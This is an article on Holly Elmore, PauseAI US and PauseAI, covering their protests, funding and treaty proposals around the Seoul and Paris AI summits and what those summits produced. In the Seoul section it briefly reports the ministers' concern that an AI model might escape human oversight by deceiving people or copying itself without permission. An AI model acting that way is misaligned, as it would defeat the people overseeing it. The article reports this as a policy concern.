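# Holly Elmore and the PauseAI protests around the Seoul and Paris AI summits

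## Elmore, the two PauseAI organisations and the AI summits

Holly Elmore is the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI US shares its name and central demand with PauseAI, a separate and slightly older organisation that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023 and that is also called PauseAI Global. Campaigners from both organisations have timed protests to the AI summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. Most of the organisations' leaders fear existential risk, the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

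Elmore took a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, where from 2014 to 2020 she also organised for effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. She then studied the welfare of wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. The dates come from a fundraising appeal by PauseAI US (2024), and Goldman's *Fortune* article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) describes much the same career. Effective altruists around her had been discussing the dangers of AI for about ten years, but she didn't work on the issue herself until the spring of 2023.

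In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a podcast interview from early 2024, she explained what had changed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Polls in April then showed wide public support for regulation. People in AI safety had long told one another that the public would never follow the argument and that politicians would think it crazy. Elmore decided this was no longer true and expected her colleagues to agree. They were less keen than she had hoped, and she, as she put it, "ended up ultimately doing it myself". She wrote in a short Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, that she had seen a role for herself "that wasn't being tried".

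Elmore organised her first protest before she had an organisation to run. On 29 September 2023, 25 people gathered at Meta's building in San Francisco to object to the company publishing its language models for anyone to download. Another group, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), advertised the protest with the words "Stand with Holly Elmore for AI safety!", and PauseAI marks it "not officially PauseAI" in its list of past protests.

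### Two organisations with one name

Meindertsma had put his job on hold to start PauseAI, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI is a Dutch foundation, and Meindertsma chairs its small unpaid board. Its *Legal information* lists PauseAI US separately, as a California nonprofit registered on 24 January 2024, with Elmore as its contact. Maxime Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who had led the French group, later became PauseAI's chief executive, according to its *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. Elmore has led PauseAI US throughout.

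PauseAI US was more independent of PauseAI than a branch is of its head office. PauseAI described its national groups as responsible for strategy in their own countries, typically with their own websites, social media accounts and legal entities, and said their leaders met regularly to coordinate. *About Us* lists Elmore among the heads of "national chapters", but also describes organisations like PauseAI US as running their own campaigns "while we coordinate globally". For an international protest day, PauseAI therefore coordinated the event across countries and the American organisers ran the American part. PauseAI has since described itself in more centralised terms, as a federation whose executive team sets campaign themes for PauseAI chapters to adapt. In 2026 it publicly broke with the American leadership, a split discussed on LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed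 PauseAI US*.

The two organisations were also funded separately. In November 2024 Elmore's organisation had enough money to last until the end of the year, after receiving nothing in the main grant round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an important source of money for AI safety groups. It asked donors for $150,000 to carry it to the middle of 2025. It spent $260,000 a year on salaries and about $24,000 on running costs. Specific events needed only $7,500 to $15,000, at most a twentieth of the budget, because protests relied mainly on the work of staff and volunteers. One donor who gave $90,000 intended to make a similar gift to PauseAI. The British group, by contrast, got its funding from PauseAI, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Goldman reports that PauseAI's largest funder by April 2026 was the Future of Life Institute.

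With that budget PauseAI US employed three people: Elmore, an operations director named Lee Green, and Felix De Simone, who lobbied Congress from Washington. Its programme for the first half of 2025 consisted of a protest every quarter, monthly flyering and social events, and lobbying. De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices by November 2024, and PauseAI US later counted 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. PauseAI's plan for 2024 and 2025 focused more on the network itself. It meant to recruit and train volunteers, pass donations on to projects, organise protests and update its policy proposal, which was also the text PauseAI US lobbied for.

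### What the campaign wanted to pause

PauseAI's proposal, in the version dated 9 October 2024 (PauseAI, 2024), calls for a halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until their makers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, or if its developers can expect it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Governments would allow such training only if someone could guarantee the system's safety. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

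PauseAI also wants an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve deployments, as well as new training runs above a certain size. Its example of such a size is one billion parameters, a thousandth of the threshold for the pause itself, so a developer working well below GPT-4's level would still need permission. PauseAI lists ways to detect violations, such as tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. It argues that these could work because so few firms make the chips.

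The pause has no end date. PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem, roughly how to make an AI system reliably do what people intend, may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow the training. The version issued on 4 February 2025 (PauseAI, 2025) uses the term "temporary pause" and replaces the comparison with GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But the conditions for lifting the pause are the same, so "temporary" reflects a hope about research rather than a time limit.

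Elmore was blunter, telling The Inside View that she meant an "indefinite global pause" on AI more advanced than what already existed, ideally through a United Nations treaty like those against nuclear proliferation. She thought that if fifty years of pause brought no assurance of safety, people might have to try not to build this kind of technology at all. She would still have welcomed weaker measures, such as a hardware licensing scheme, which she said would slow things down. She rated a ban on models able to carry out very demanding tasks on their own, such as running a town, as perhaps a "60th percentile" outcome.

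In the same interview she argued against the "surgical pause", a term she associated with the blogger Scott Alexander. Under this approach, developers would keep learning from stronger models for as long as that is safe and stop just before the danger begins. Elmore granted that this would be best if anyone could do it, but she objected that nobody knows where that point is, and that people who did know would already have solved much of the problem. She also argued that pausing early leaves a safety margin that a last-moment pause does not, because someone who breaks an early pause with a stock of leftover chips still has a long way to go before reaching anything dangerous. Her objection that nobody knows when to stop is hard to answer if the plan depends on picking the right moment in advance. It has less force against a rule that triggers when a model passes some agreed test, although her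 doubt that anyone knows which capabilities signal danger applies there too.

The campaigners want a treaty because they think companies will not give up an advantage for long while their rivals keep training, and PauseAI thinks countries are in the same position. PauseAI also says that individual governments "can and should" act at once, above all the United States or California, home to virtually all the leading companies. The two claims are compatible if a national pause is a beginning and only an international one can last, but they left the American campaigners with two audiences. De Simone linked the two by telling congressional staff that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is less like a weapon than like a "doomsday device" that ruins everyone no matter who builds it. If so, a treaty would serve American interests even given the rivalry with China. This argument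 depends on lawmakers believing that the winner could not control what it had built, since those who think it could will see a reason to race.

### Why a summit, and what Bletchley Park produced

PauseAI argues in *Why we need AI Safety Summits* that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit", because countries have to meet to negotiate a treaty. Its main precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The layer has gradually begun to recover as a result. PauseAI also cites the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which led governments to ban or restrict long-lived pollutants such as DDT and PCBs.

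These cases show that states can agree to give up profitable products because of a shared danger, but they are a weaker guide to AI. Both treaties dealt with substances already in use, whose effects scientists could measure, and manufacturers could replace many of them. PauseAI was asking governments to forgo a technology that did not yet exist to prevent a harm that had not yet happened, and the technology's backers expected enormous wealth from it. The precedent also doesn't explain why a summit should end in a treaty when its hosts have not set out to write one. By February 2025 PauseAI conceded that the summits had produced nothing legally binding, and it was calling for a new and faster process that would include both the United States and China and allow no single country a veto.

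In 2023, PauseAI's first goal was to persuade a government to hold an AI summit. The British government announced the AI Safety Summit within weeks of the group's earliest protests. PauseAI points to the timing but offers no evidence that the protests had an influence. About 100 people attended by invitation at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. All 28 countries present signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged risks from AI, including "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This was progress for campaigners who had spent the year trying to get such fears taken seriously, but the declaration was not binding. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had said beforehand that pausing AI development would be "premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls". PauseAI (2023) quoted these remarks when it called supporters to a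 protest at Bletchley Park on the opening day. The summit's most useful result for the movement may have been the promise of two more, in Seoul and Paris.

### The protest of 21 October 2023

PauseAI had already held an international protest eleven days before the summit opened. Elmore (2023) announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 20 October in *TOMORROW*, a post under her name alone, and called it the largest AI safety protest to date. Most of the post, from the list of locations onward, matches almost word for word the page that PauseAI (2023) put up for the event. The opening appeal does not appear on that page and sounds more like an organiser talking to people she knows. In it, Elmore tells effective altruists that money and intellectual support cannot replace turning up in person, and she promises drinks afterwards.

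Protesters made the same demands in every city. They wanted policymakers to ban companies from building a superintelligence, with rules that apply before training starts, because they argued that a capability is hard to contain once it exists. They wanted companies to say openly that they would support a pause in principle, and people invited to the summit to put safety ahead of economic growth and "be the adult in the room". Meindertsma spoke for the protest in the press release. He praised Britain for its leadership but complained of a lack of urgency, citing forecasts of human-level AI in 2026.

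The sources give different numbers of participating countries. Elmore's announcement lists seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. PauseAI's press release lists eight countries, leaving out Boston but including Jerusalem and Berlin. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post of 12 October by Miller, Elmore and joepio (2023), gives seven countries (joepio is Meindertsma's username). All three were written before the protests and describe plans. A few months later, Elmore spoke of seven protests around the world, which matches her own list, so seven locations in six countries is probably the best figure. The other figures most likely differ because some local organisers dropped out and others joined late.

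Elmore ran the San Francisco protest in a city park, with the participants in orange shirts. PauseAI US did not yet exist as a legal entity, so she was working as an American organiser within PauseAI's international day. She gave The Inside View no attendance figure, but said that the shirts got a little more attention online and that the press showed less interest than she had expected, and much less than in the Meta protest three weeks earlier. She was not sure why, but thought the novelty might have gone. She also suspected that reporters could understand a crowd outside a company's door demanding that the company stop, but had more trouble with people in a Californian park declaring solidarity with people elsewhere about a meeting in England. "It might've just been too tenuous", she said. This was partly why she chose OpenAI's offices for her next protest, in February 2024.

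## The May 2024 protests before the Seoul summit

PauseAI supporters protested around the world on 13 May 2024, eight days before the AI Seoul Summit opened. Gordon's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024), in *TIME*, reports protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) lists fourteen cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. The two counts agree if the United States had two protests, in New York and San Francisco, and every other country had one. The number of locations had doubled since October 2023, when protesters gathered in seven.

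These counts show how many places had someone willing to organise a protest, but not how many people came. Reporters gave headcounts for only two cities. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, saw about a dozen people outside OpenAI's headquarters, and Gordon saw about 20 in London. If the other twelve cities drew similar crowds, the worldwide total was between 170 and 280. It may well have been lower, since San Francisco and London had hosted protests before and some of the others probably had not. Neither Gordon nor DailyAI gives a source for the number of protest locations. A reporter in London could hardly have checked thirteen countries in a day, so those numbers most likely came from PauseAI.

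There is little documentation of the New York protest. DailyAI lists the city but doesn't say how many people came or who organised the protest, and KQED reported only on San Francisco. San Francisco is therefore the only American city with a reported turnout. An early draft of PauseAI's page for the day lists only San Francisco and Berlin, which suggests that New York joined later.

That turnout was no larger than at Elmore's earlier protests in the city. She had brought 25 people to Meta's building in September 2023, and "dozens" had come to OpenAI's offices in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*. The February protest had some advantages, because a second group, No AGI, had joined in and OpenAI had just dropped its ban on military uses of its models, giving people a new grievance. Elmore had also scheduled it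 for the end of the working day, whereas the May protest took place on a Monday morning. The smaller crowd does not necessarily mean that support had fallen, but it fits what she told The Inside View before the February protest, that she had "reached a plateau in numbers" and was looking for ways to make small groups more effective.

### Ministers and engineers

PauseAI's draft page repeated the October demands almost unchanged and mistakenly described 13 May as a Saturday, the weekday of the October protest. Some ministers were not planning to attend the Seoul summit, and PauseAI says it organised the protest to persuade them to go and to start negotiating a treaty towards a pause. DailyAI reports that PauseAI also wanted the summit to make an international AI safety agency its main goal.

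These were large requests for an event that PauseAI itself called a "virtual mini summit". It was scheduled for two days, one of them largely online. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* had proposed that delegates first spend a few days learning how neural networks work, why alignment is hard and what governments could do about it, and then negotiate the treaty.

Protesters in London chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose minister, Michelle Donelan, was responsible for Britain's part in the summit. The San Francisco protesters targeted OpenAI. One protester's sign there read "When in doubt, pause", according to KQED, and another urged the company's engineers to follow their consciences and quit. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI spokesperson, connected the protest to Seoul by telling KQED that regulators should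 establish that companies have no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority.

Resigning from an AI company does nothing directly to bring about a treaty, and PauseAI's draft page did not ask engineers to do it. The call to quit may have been one protester's own idea. When Elmore planned the February protest, she expected people to bring whatever signs they liked, and she wanted events simple enough to join without a briefing. But the slogan also matches an argument she had made in her own name. She thought a small group had unusual leverage over OpenAI's staff and people thinking of working there. People she knew had taken jobs at the company for reasons she understood, and she believed they would never have done so if the work had carried a social stigma.

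One objection to this approach is that the employees most likely to listen are those who already worry about safety, and if they leave, the company loses its internal critics. Elmore did not think this would be much of a loss, because in her view OpenAI's safety staff were not pursuing a strategy that would make AI fundamentally safe. She thought people who really cared about the problem should not work for such companies at all. Whether she was right depends on how much those employees were achieving, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

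On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a faster version of its leading model, in a livestream that demonstrated new audio and video abilities, including reading a person's mood from their face. The timing was probably a coincidence, since PauseAI's draft page gives the Seoul summit as its reason for protesting and does not mention a launch. KQED's headline still mentioned the launch and then the protesters, and DailyAI also contrasted the two. After the October protest, Elmore had suspected that journalists struggled with a Californian protest about a meeting abroad. This time they could report on protesters outside OpenAI's office asking the company to stop as it launched a new product. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment.

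### Elmore's part

KQED quotes Shapira and Meindertsma but not Elmore, and does not say whether she was there. It calls the group PauseAI without distinguishing the international organisation from PauseAI US. PauseAI US probably organised the San Francisco protest, given how the two organisations divided the work, but KQED does not confirm this. Shapira's statements to KQED should not be attributed to Elmore.

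Her views appeared instead in *Wired*'s report on the protests, where she said she wanted the movement to be a "broad church" that included artists and writers. PauseAI US has since described its supporters as a coalition of people who want a pause for any reason, including artists angry about copyright, actors protecting their digital likenesses and campaigners against deepfakes. The crowd in London was already something like this. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, told the crowd that AI companies could not be trusted because of how they treated their workers and because they were "literally stealing" other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for her work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT appeared, though she came mainly because she feared what later models might do.

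Such a coalition is appealing because its members do not have to agree on which danger matters most, but they would not all benefit equally from a pause. PauseAI was asking for a halt to models more powerful than GPT-4, and Steele had lost work to a model that already existed. A pause might have kept her position from getting worse, but it would not have brought her clients back. Artists who object to the use of their work in existing models would need another remedy, such as payment or a change in copyright law.

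*Wired* also found the protesters divided over tactics. Elmore had already told The Inside View that PauseAI should not disrupt anything. Her group was among the first in the field, and she wanted its conduct to be "unimpeachable". She did not think disruption was always wrong, and she could imagine a separate organisation using stunts. In 2024 Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been involved in the campaign, founded such an organisation, Stop AI. They had pressed for illegal civil disobedience, and Elmore later told Goldman that she had "kicked them out".

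Elmore also joined a panel at the AI Safety Summit Talks, a free online event held on the evening of 21 May, between the summit's two days. The organiser, the Existential Risk Observatory, tries to reduce the risk from AI by informing public debate. It had announced that Donelan would open the event. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, gave the main talk. Elmore was the only professional activist among the six panellists. The others were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and journalists from *TIME*, *The Economist* and the Dutch newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*.

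David Wood, who chaired the discussion, confirmed two days later that she had taken part. Wood's *A potential goldmine of unanswered questions* (2024) lists all 88 audience questions in order of popularity but none of the answers, so it does not show what Elmore argued. The questions suggest that the audience was interested in her subject. The person who asked the eleventh noted that a new paper in *Science* by Bengio and others stopped short of calling for a global moratorium, and asked whether a moratorium was now the most prudent course. Bengio discussed the paper at the event, according to The Millennium Project's *AI summit in Korea* (2024). The fourteenth question was what the speakers thought of PauseAI. In a less popular one, someone suggested that people calling for a pause were afraid of losing their jobs. Someone else asked people to "stop interrupting the only woman on the panel",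 who was Elmore.

### What the governments agreed in Seoul

The summit was smaller than the one at Bletchley Park. Before the summit opened, KQED, citing Reuters, reported that far fewer participants were expected and that Brazil's government and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had decided not to go. The South Korean president and the British prime minister chaired a video meeting of leaders on 21 May, and ministers met in Seoul the next day.

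Ministers from 27 countries and a European Union representative signed a statement on the second day. They accepted that an AI model could pose severe risks if it helped terrorists or other non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals for the next summit in France. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

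Neither this statement nor the shorter declaration that ten countries and the European Union signed the day before calls for a pause or opens treaty talks. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts, and their main verbs are "recognize", "encourage" and "plan". The clause about escaping human oversight comes close to describing the danger that PauseAI's leaders fear most. The thresholds could, in principle, be used to trigger a conditional pause, but the ministers did not say what should happen when a model crossed one. They had taken on the problem of working out where the danger begins, which Elmore thought nobody could solve in time, and companies could go on training models in the meantime.

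China had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months before the ministers' meeting. Its representatives joined the discussions at the meeting, but China is not on the list of signatories, a further setback for anyone who wanted a global agreement.

### The companies' promises

The summit's best-known result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed on 21 May. They agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they measure the risks of their most advanced models. Donelan described the frameworks as setting levels of risk beyond which the companies would not release a model. Companies without a framework were to publish one before the summit in France. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the signatories, along with companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. OpenAI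 also signed, eight days after the protest outside its headquarters. Other organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

PauseAI was unimpressed and wrote in its account of the summit that companies had "ignored" earlier voluntary commitments. There was some evidence for this. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a *Politico* report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the promised access to Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body set up to do the testing. The British government told Computer Weekly that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would make them compulsory.

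"Ignored" is still a little strong, since the delay was less than six months and one company apparently complied. The Seoul commitments were also easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework by a given date. Checking whether the company follows it when a rival is about to release a better model is much harder. PauseAI's case for a treaty is based on that competitive pressure, which the commitments did not remove.

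Others thought the summit had gone well, including some who shared PauseAI's fears. Imane Bello, who led the Future of Life Institute's work on the summit, called it a success, although her colleague Tegmark used the occasion to accuse large technology companies of distracting attention from existential risk, as tobacco companies had once delayed regulation. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, acknowledged in *The AI Seoul Summit* that attendance was down, and saw some merit in the complaint that adding "innovation" and "inclusivity" to the agenda had diluted the focus on safety. But they pointed out that Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced safety institutes, joining Britain and the United States, and that ten countries and the European Union had agreed in Seoul that such institutes should cooperate.

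This is the stronger argument that Seoul achieved something, because public institutes can build expertise that does not belong to the companies. Governments also followed up, and the United States called the network's first meeting for November 2024 in San Francisco. PauseAI considered China's absence from the network a missed opportunity. The delays after Bletchley had already exposed another weakness, which was that the institutes could test a model before its release only if the company that built it gave them access.

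## The February 2025 protests and the Paris summit's turn from safety

Officials from the new AI safety institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit. France had renamed the next full summit, planned for February 2025, the AI Action Summit, so some people in PauseAI hoped that the San Francisco talks would continue what Bletchley had started. One of them argued for this on PauseAI's chat server in *2024 November SF AI Safety Summit* (2024), complaining that France had "removed all focus on safety" and put an AI sceptic in charge. The post seems to treat the institutes' meeting and an invitation-only conference on safety frameworks for companies and researchers as a single event. It suggested a protest in the city, where PauseAI had many members, and a mailing campaign to tell visiting ministers that a pause was urgent and feasible. The writer also wanted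 the organisers to invite China, mistakenly believing that it had been absent from Seoul.

PauseAI US wrote to the people attending. It ran online workshops where volunteers prepared "supportive emails" expressing hope for a global treaty to pause frontier development. The friendly tone made sense because institute staff could not make a treaty themselves but were among the officials most likely to take the danger seriously.

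PauseAI US was also advertising a protest for 22 November at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. There is no clear record of why Elmore picked that date or whether the protest went ahead. A link with the meetings is plausible, given the city and the month. But in its fundraising appeal, the organisation distinguishes protests against the industry from protests that support international cooperation, and mentions Anthropic only as an example of a company target. Elmore also already preferred to protest at company offices, which would be reason enough to choose Anthropic.

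### New York and seventeen other places

PauseAI called for protests between 7 and 11 February 2025, and the Paris summit took place on the last two of those days. PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists 18 places in 16 countries, compared with 14 cities in 13 countries the previous May. Three were in Norway, and others included Kinshasa, Brazzaville and N'Djaména. The organisers in Zürich and Milan had not yet announced details. New York was the only American place on the list, which did not include San Francisco, where Elmore had organised all her early protests.

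In its later history of the movement, PauseAI describes the February protest as larger than the one in May and says that it added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The original list does not include Kenya, but it does include Chad and the Republic of the Congo, which the history omits. A Kenyan group may have joined late, since PauseAI was still inviting people to organise protests in their own cities when it published the list, or someone may have misremembered.

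PauseAI NYC planned three days of protest at the Puck Building in Manhattan. It titled its invitation for 9 February *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (SUNDAY)* and reused the text for the summit's second day as *NYC AI Safety Protest for Paris AI Summit (TUESDAY)*, with a separate sign-up for the Monday. Neither invitation mentions Elmore or PauseAI US. Much of the wording also appears in PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest for AI Safety (Stockholm, Sweden)*, so PauseAI NYC was probably adapting a text that PauseAI had shared with all its organisers. The New York group hoped to persuade delegates to "vote to enforce AI safety at an international level", although the summit was heading for a declaration that countries could sign or ignore.

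It is unknown how many people came to the Puck Building, or whether all three protests happened. In *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, a report for the local paper *Westminster Extra*, Jones wrote that about 20 people met in London's Parliament Square on the Sunday. That is the same number as in May 2024. In Melbourne, the event page for PauseAI Australia's *AI Safety Protest, Melbourne, Australia (by PauseAI)* lists 13 people as having gone, though this may count sign-ups. If each of the 18 places drew 13 to 20 people, the total would have been between about 230 and 360. That is more than a similar estimate gives for May, but only because there were more places.

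In June 2025 PauseAI gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office for what it called its biggest protest yet, and *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* puts the turnout at about 60. If so, probably no single protest in February, including the one in Paris, drew more than that. The June crowd was three times the size of the one in Parliament Square, which fits Elmore's view that companies make better targets than summits. But PauseAI also held its first training conference that month, and visiting volunteers may have added to the turnout.

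Some of the February events were hardly conventional protests. PauseAI's *International Paris AI Summit Protest (Victoria, Canada)* offered pizza, sign-making and a group photograph, followed by a silent candlelit vigil for anyone afraid of the future, whether because of war, capitalism, communism or asteroids. In Copenhagen, the organiser promised printed signs for everyone who registered and dinner afterwards at PauseAI Denmark's expense, according to *2 PauseAI Copenhagen protest* (2025). The French group, Pause IA, had planned a day of talks in Paris just before the summit. Its *Presentation Document* gives the working title "Solutions Forum for Human-Compatible AI", but the group did not yet have a fixed date or an auditorium.

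Elmore's role in these events is unclear. The New York protest may have been the quarterly protest PauseAI US had planned for early 2025, and the organisation's shortage of money may help explain why there was no event in San Francisco. Its firmest plans for those months were in Washington, where De Simone meant to speak to more than 50 further congressional offices in six months and hold briefings for their staff, including one on why international coordination was feasible.

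Stop AI took no part in PauseAI's international protest but held its own protest at OpenAI that February. Its demands go further than PauseAI's. It wants the US government to shut down OpenAI and permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

### A softer request

In May 2024 PauseAI had asked ministers to start negotiating a treaty towards a pause. For Paris its main request was that AI safety "should be the focus" of the summit. The organisers had planned sessions on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance, and PauseAI complained that this left very little time for safety. It made the same request in a petition to the organisers and national delegations. *Thanks for supporting our petition that AI-safety should be the focus* (Vinje, 2025), an update from 4 February, describes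 it as PauseAI Global's petition, covering future summits as well as Paris, but does not give the number of signatures.

PauseAI also proposed that the delegates work on global treaties and regulations to reduce serious and existential risks and to restrain the companies racing to build more capable systems. It wanted them to discuss what each country could do to protect people from AI, and to plan international bodies to enforce the treaties. In the Stockholm version, these bodies would need enough money and authority to be effective.

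A treaty was still PauseAI's first demand, but none of the proposals mentioned a pause. The call to protest mentioned it only in a description of PauseAI at the end. According to Jones, supporters in London were more direct and asked the delegates in Paris to agree to an "AI Pause Treaty".

The softer request had some merit, because governments will not negotiate a treaty about a danger they are not discussing, and an official who thought a pause was unrealistic could still agree that the summit should spend more time on safety. But a government could grant the request without doing much. The Seoul summit had dealt with safety at length and still ended in voluntary promises. The request also came late, because the organisers had settled the agenda well before the protests began.

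### What happened in Paris

Laura Caroli argues in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that the summit's new name reflected a real change of purpose, from safety to AI adoption. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, and he announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants, ten times as many as Bletchley, from over 100 countries. Before the summit, the foreign ministry had promised in France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025) that Paris would become the "capital of the world" for AI.

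People who wanted to discuss extreme risks mostly had to do it elsewhere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who was in Paris, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that such discussions were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups hurriedly booked hotels for presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks. The first International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and published shortly before the summit, was given a back room. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for France, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction".

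CSIS gives a slightly less bleak account, reporting that some of the about 100 side events held over ten days dealt with the loss of human control. But side events do not commit governments to anything, and PauseAI had been trying to reach the people in the main hall.

JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on the summit's second day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, which The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A at Paris AI Summit* also quotes. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, a critical post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the speech at greater length, including Vance's line that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors.

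Vance's speech was especially a problem for PauseAI US, which was trying to persuade his own government. His suspicion about large companies doesn't fit a group of volunteers who want to stop those companies from training better models, though someone who shared his view could object that a pause would keep today's leading companies ahead. The bigger problem was that Vance treated American leadership in AI as the goal, an assumption De Simone's "doomsday device" argument was meant to overturn.

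Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the end of the summit. They agreed to create a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and they made vaguer promises about its environmental impact. The declaration listed "safe" among the qualities that AI should have, alongside "open", "ethical" and others. It did not mention thresholds for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready for France.

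China signed the summit declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, for different reasons. The British government said that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with "harder questions around national security". The United States reportedly disliked its references to diversity, the environment and multilateral cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had also insisted on leaving existential risk out of the text.

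Campaigners could therefore take some comfort from the British refusal, but very little from the American one. The treaty they wanted would need both the United States and China, and only China had been willing to sign a declaration that committed its signatories to almost nothing.

Many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments published their safety frameworks as promised, so one part of the earlier summits' work survived. Mowshowitz reviewed new frameworks from Amazon, Microsoft and xAI and found Microsoft's better than expected. This was partly because Microsoft said it would stop developing a model if it was dangerous enough, which resembles a pause that a single company imposes on itself. But he saw no practical barrier to Microsoft's management ignoring that promise. CSIS notes that the companies used the summit's stage to talk about new products rather than their frameworks.

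### The argument over the wider agenda

People who worry about extreme risks were scathing about the summit. When the draft declaration leaked the week before, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", as Transformer reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign. Encode, a youth-led campaign group, was alarmed by the "conspicuous erasure of safety risks" but welcomed Vance's recognition of what AI could do for people.

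Others were glad to see the subject change. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches at Georgetown University, thought that journalists had paid too much attention to the supposed victory of innovation over regulation and had missed the summit's lasting result. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), who direct AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated decisions, credited the organisers with bringing the environmental harm of AI into international politics. The wider guest list was also a gain, since the global treaty PauseAI wants would need more than a few rich countries to agree.

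But many supporters of a broader agenda were unhappy too. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West attended as delegates for the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the concentration of power in technology companies. In *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West*, they supported the summit's public-interest aims but feared that a "false urgency" about an AI arms race would overshadow them. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net was angrier. Its *AI Action Summit*, subtitled "Accelerating, whatever the cost", quotes Macron as saying "We want to accelerate". Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose main concern is extreme risk, also thought that discussion of harms AI was already causing had been "notably muted".

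These complaints suggest that the agenda put investment ahead of both present and future harms, rather than simply replacing future harms with present ones. PauseAI Australia blamed lobbying, and Transformer pointed to Cédric O, a former French digital minister who co-founded Mistral, the French AI developer that Macron promoted at the summit. The connection shows that Mistral had good access to the government, but not that it wrote the agenda. Macron was also trying to attract €109 billion in investment, which gave him his own reasons to minimize talk of catastrophe.

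In November, answering a question under its fundraising appeal, PauseAI US had called the quarrel between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about extinction a "silly feud", because not building more powerful models would help with both. The Paris summit gave the two sides a common grievance. But La Quadrature du Net's complaints begin with the use of AI in public services, which a pause on new models would not stop.

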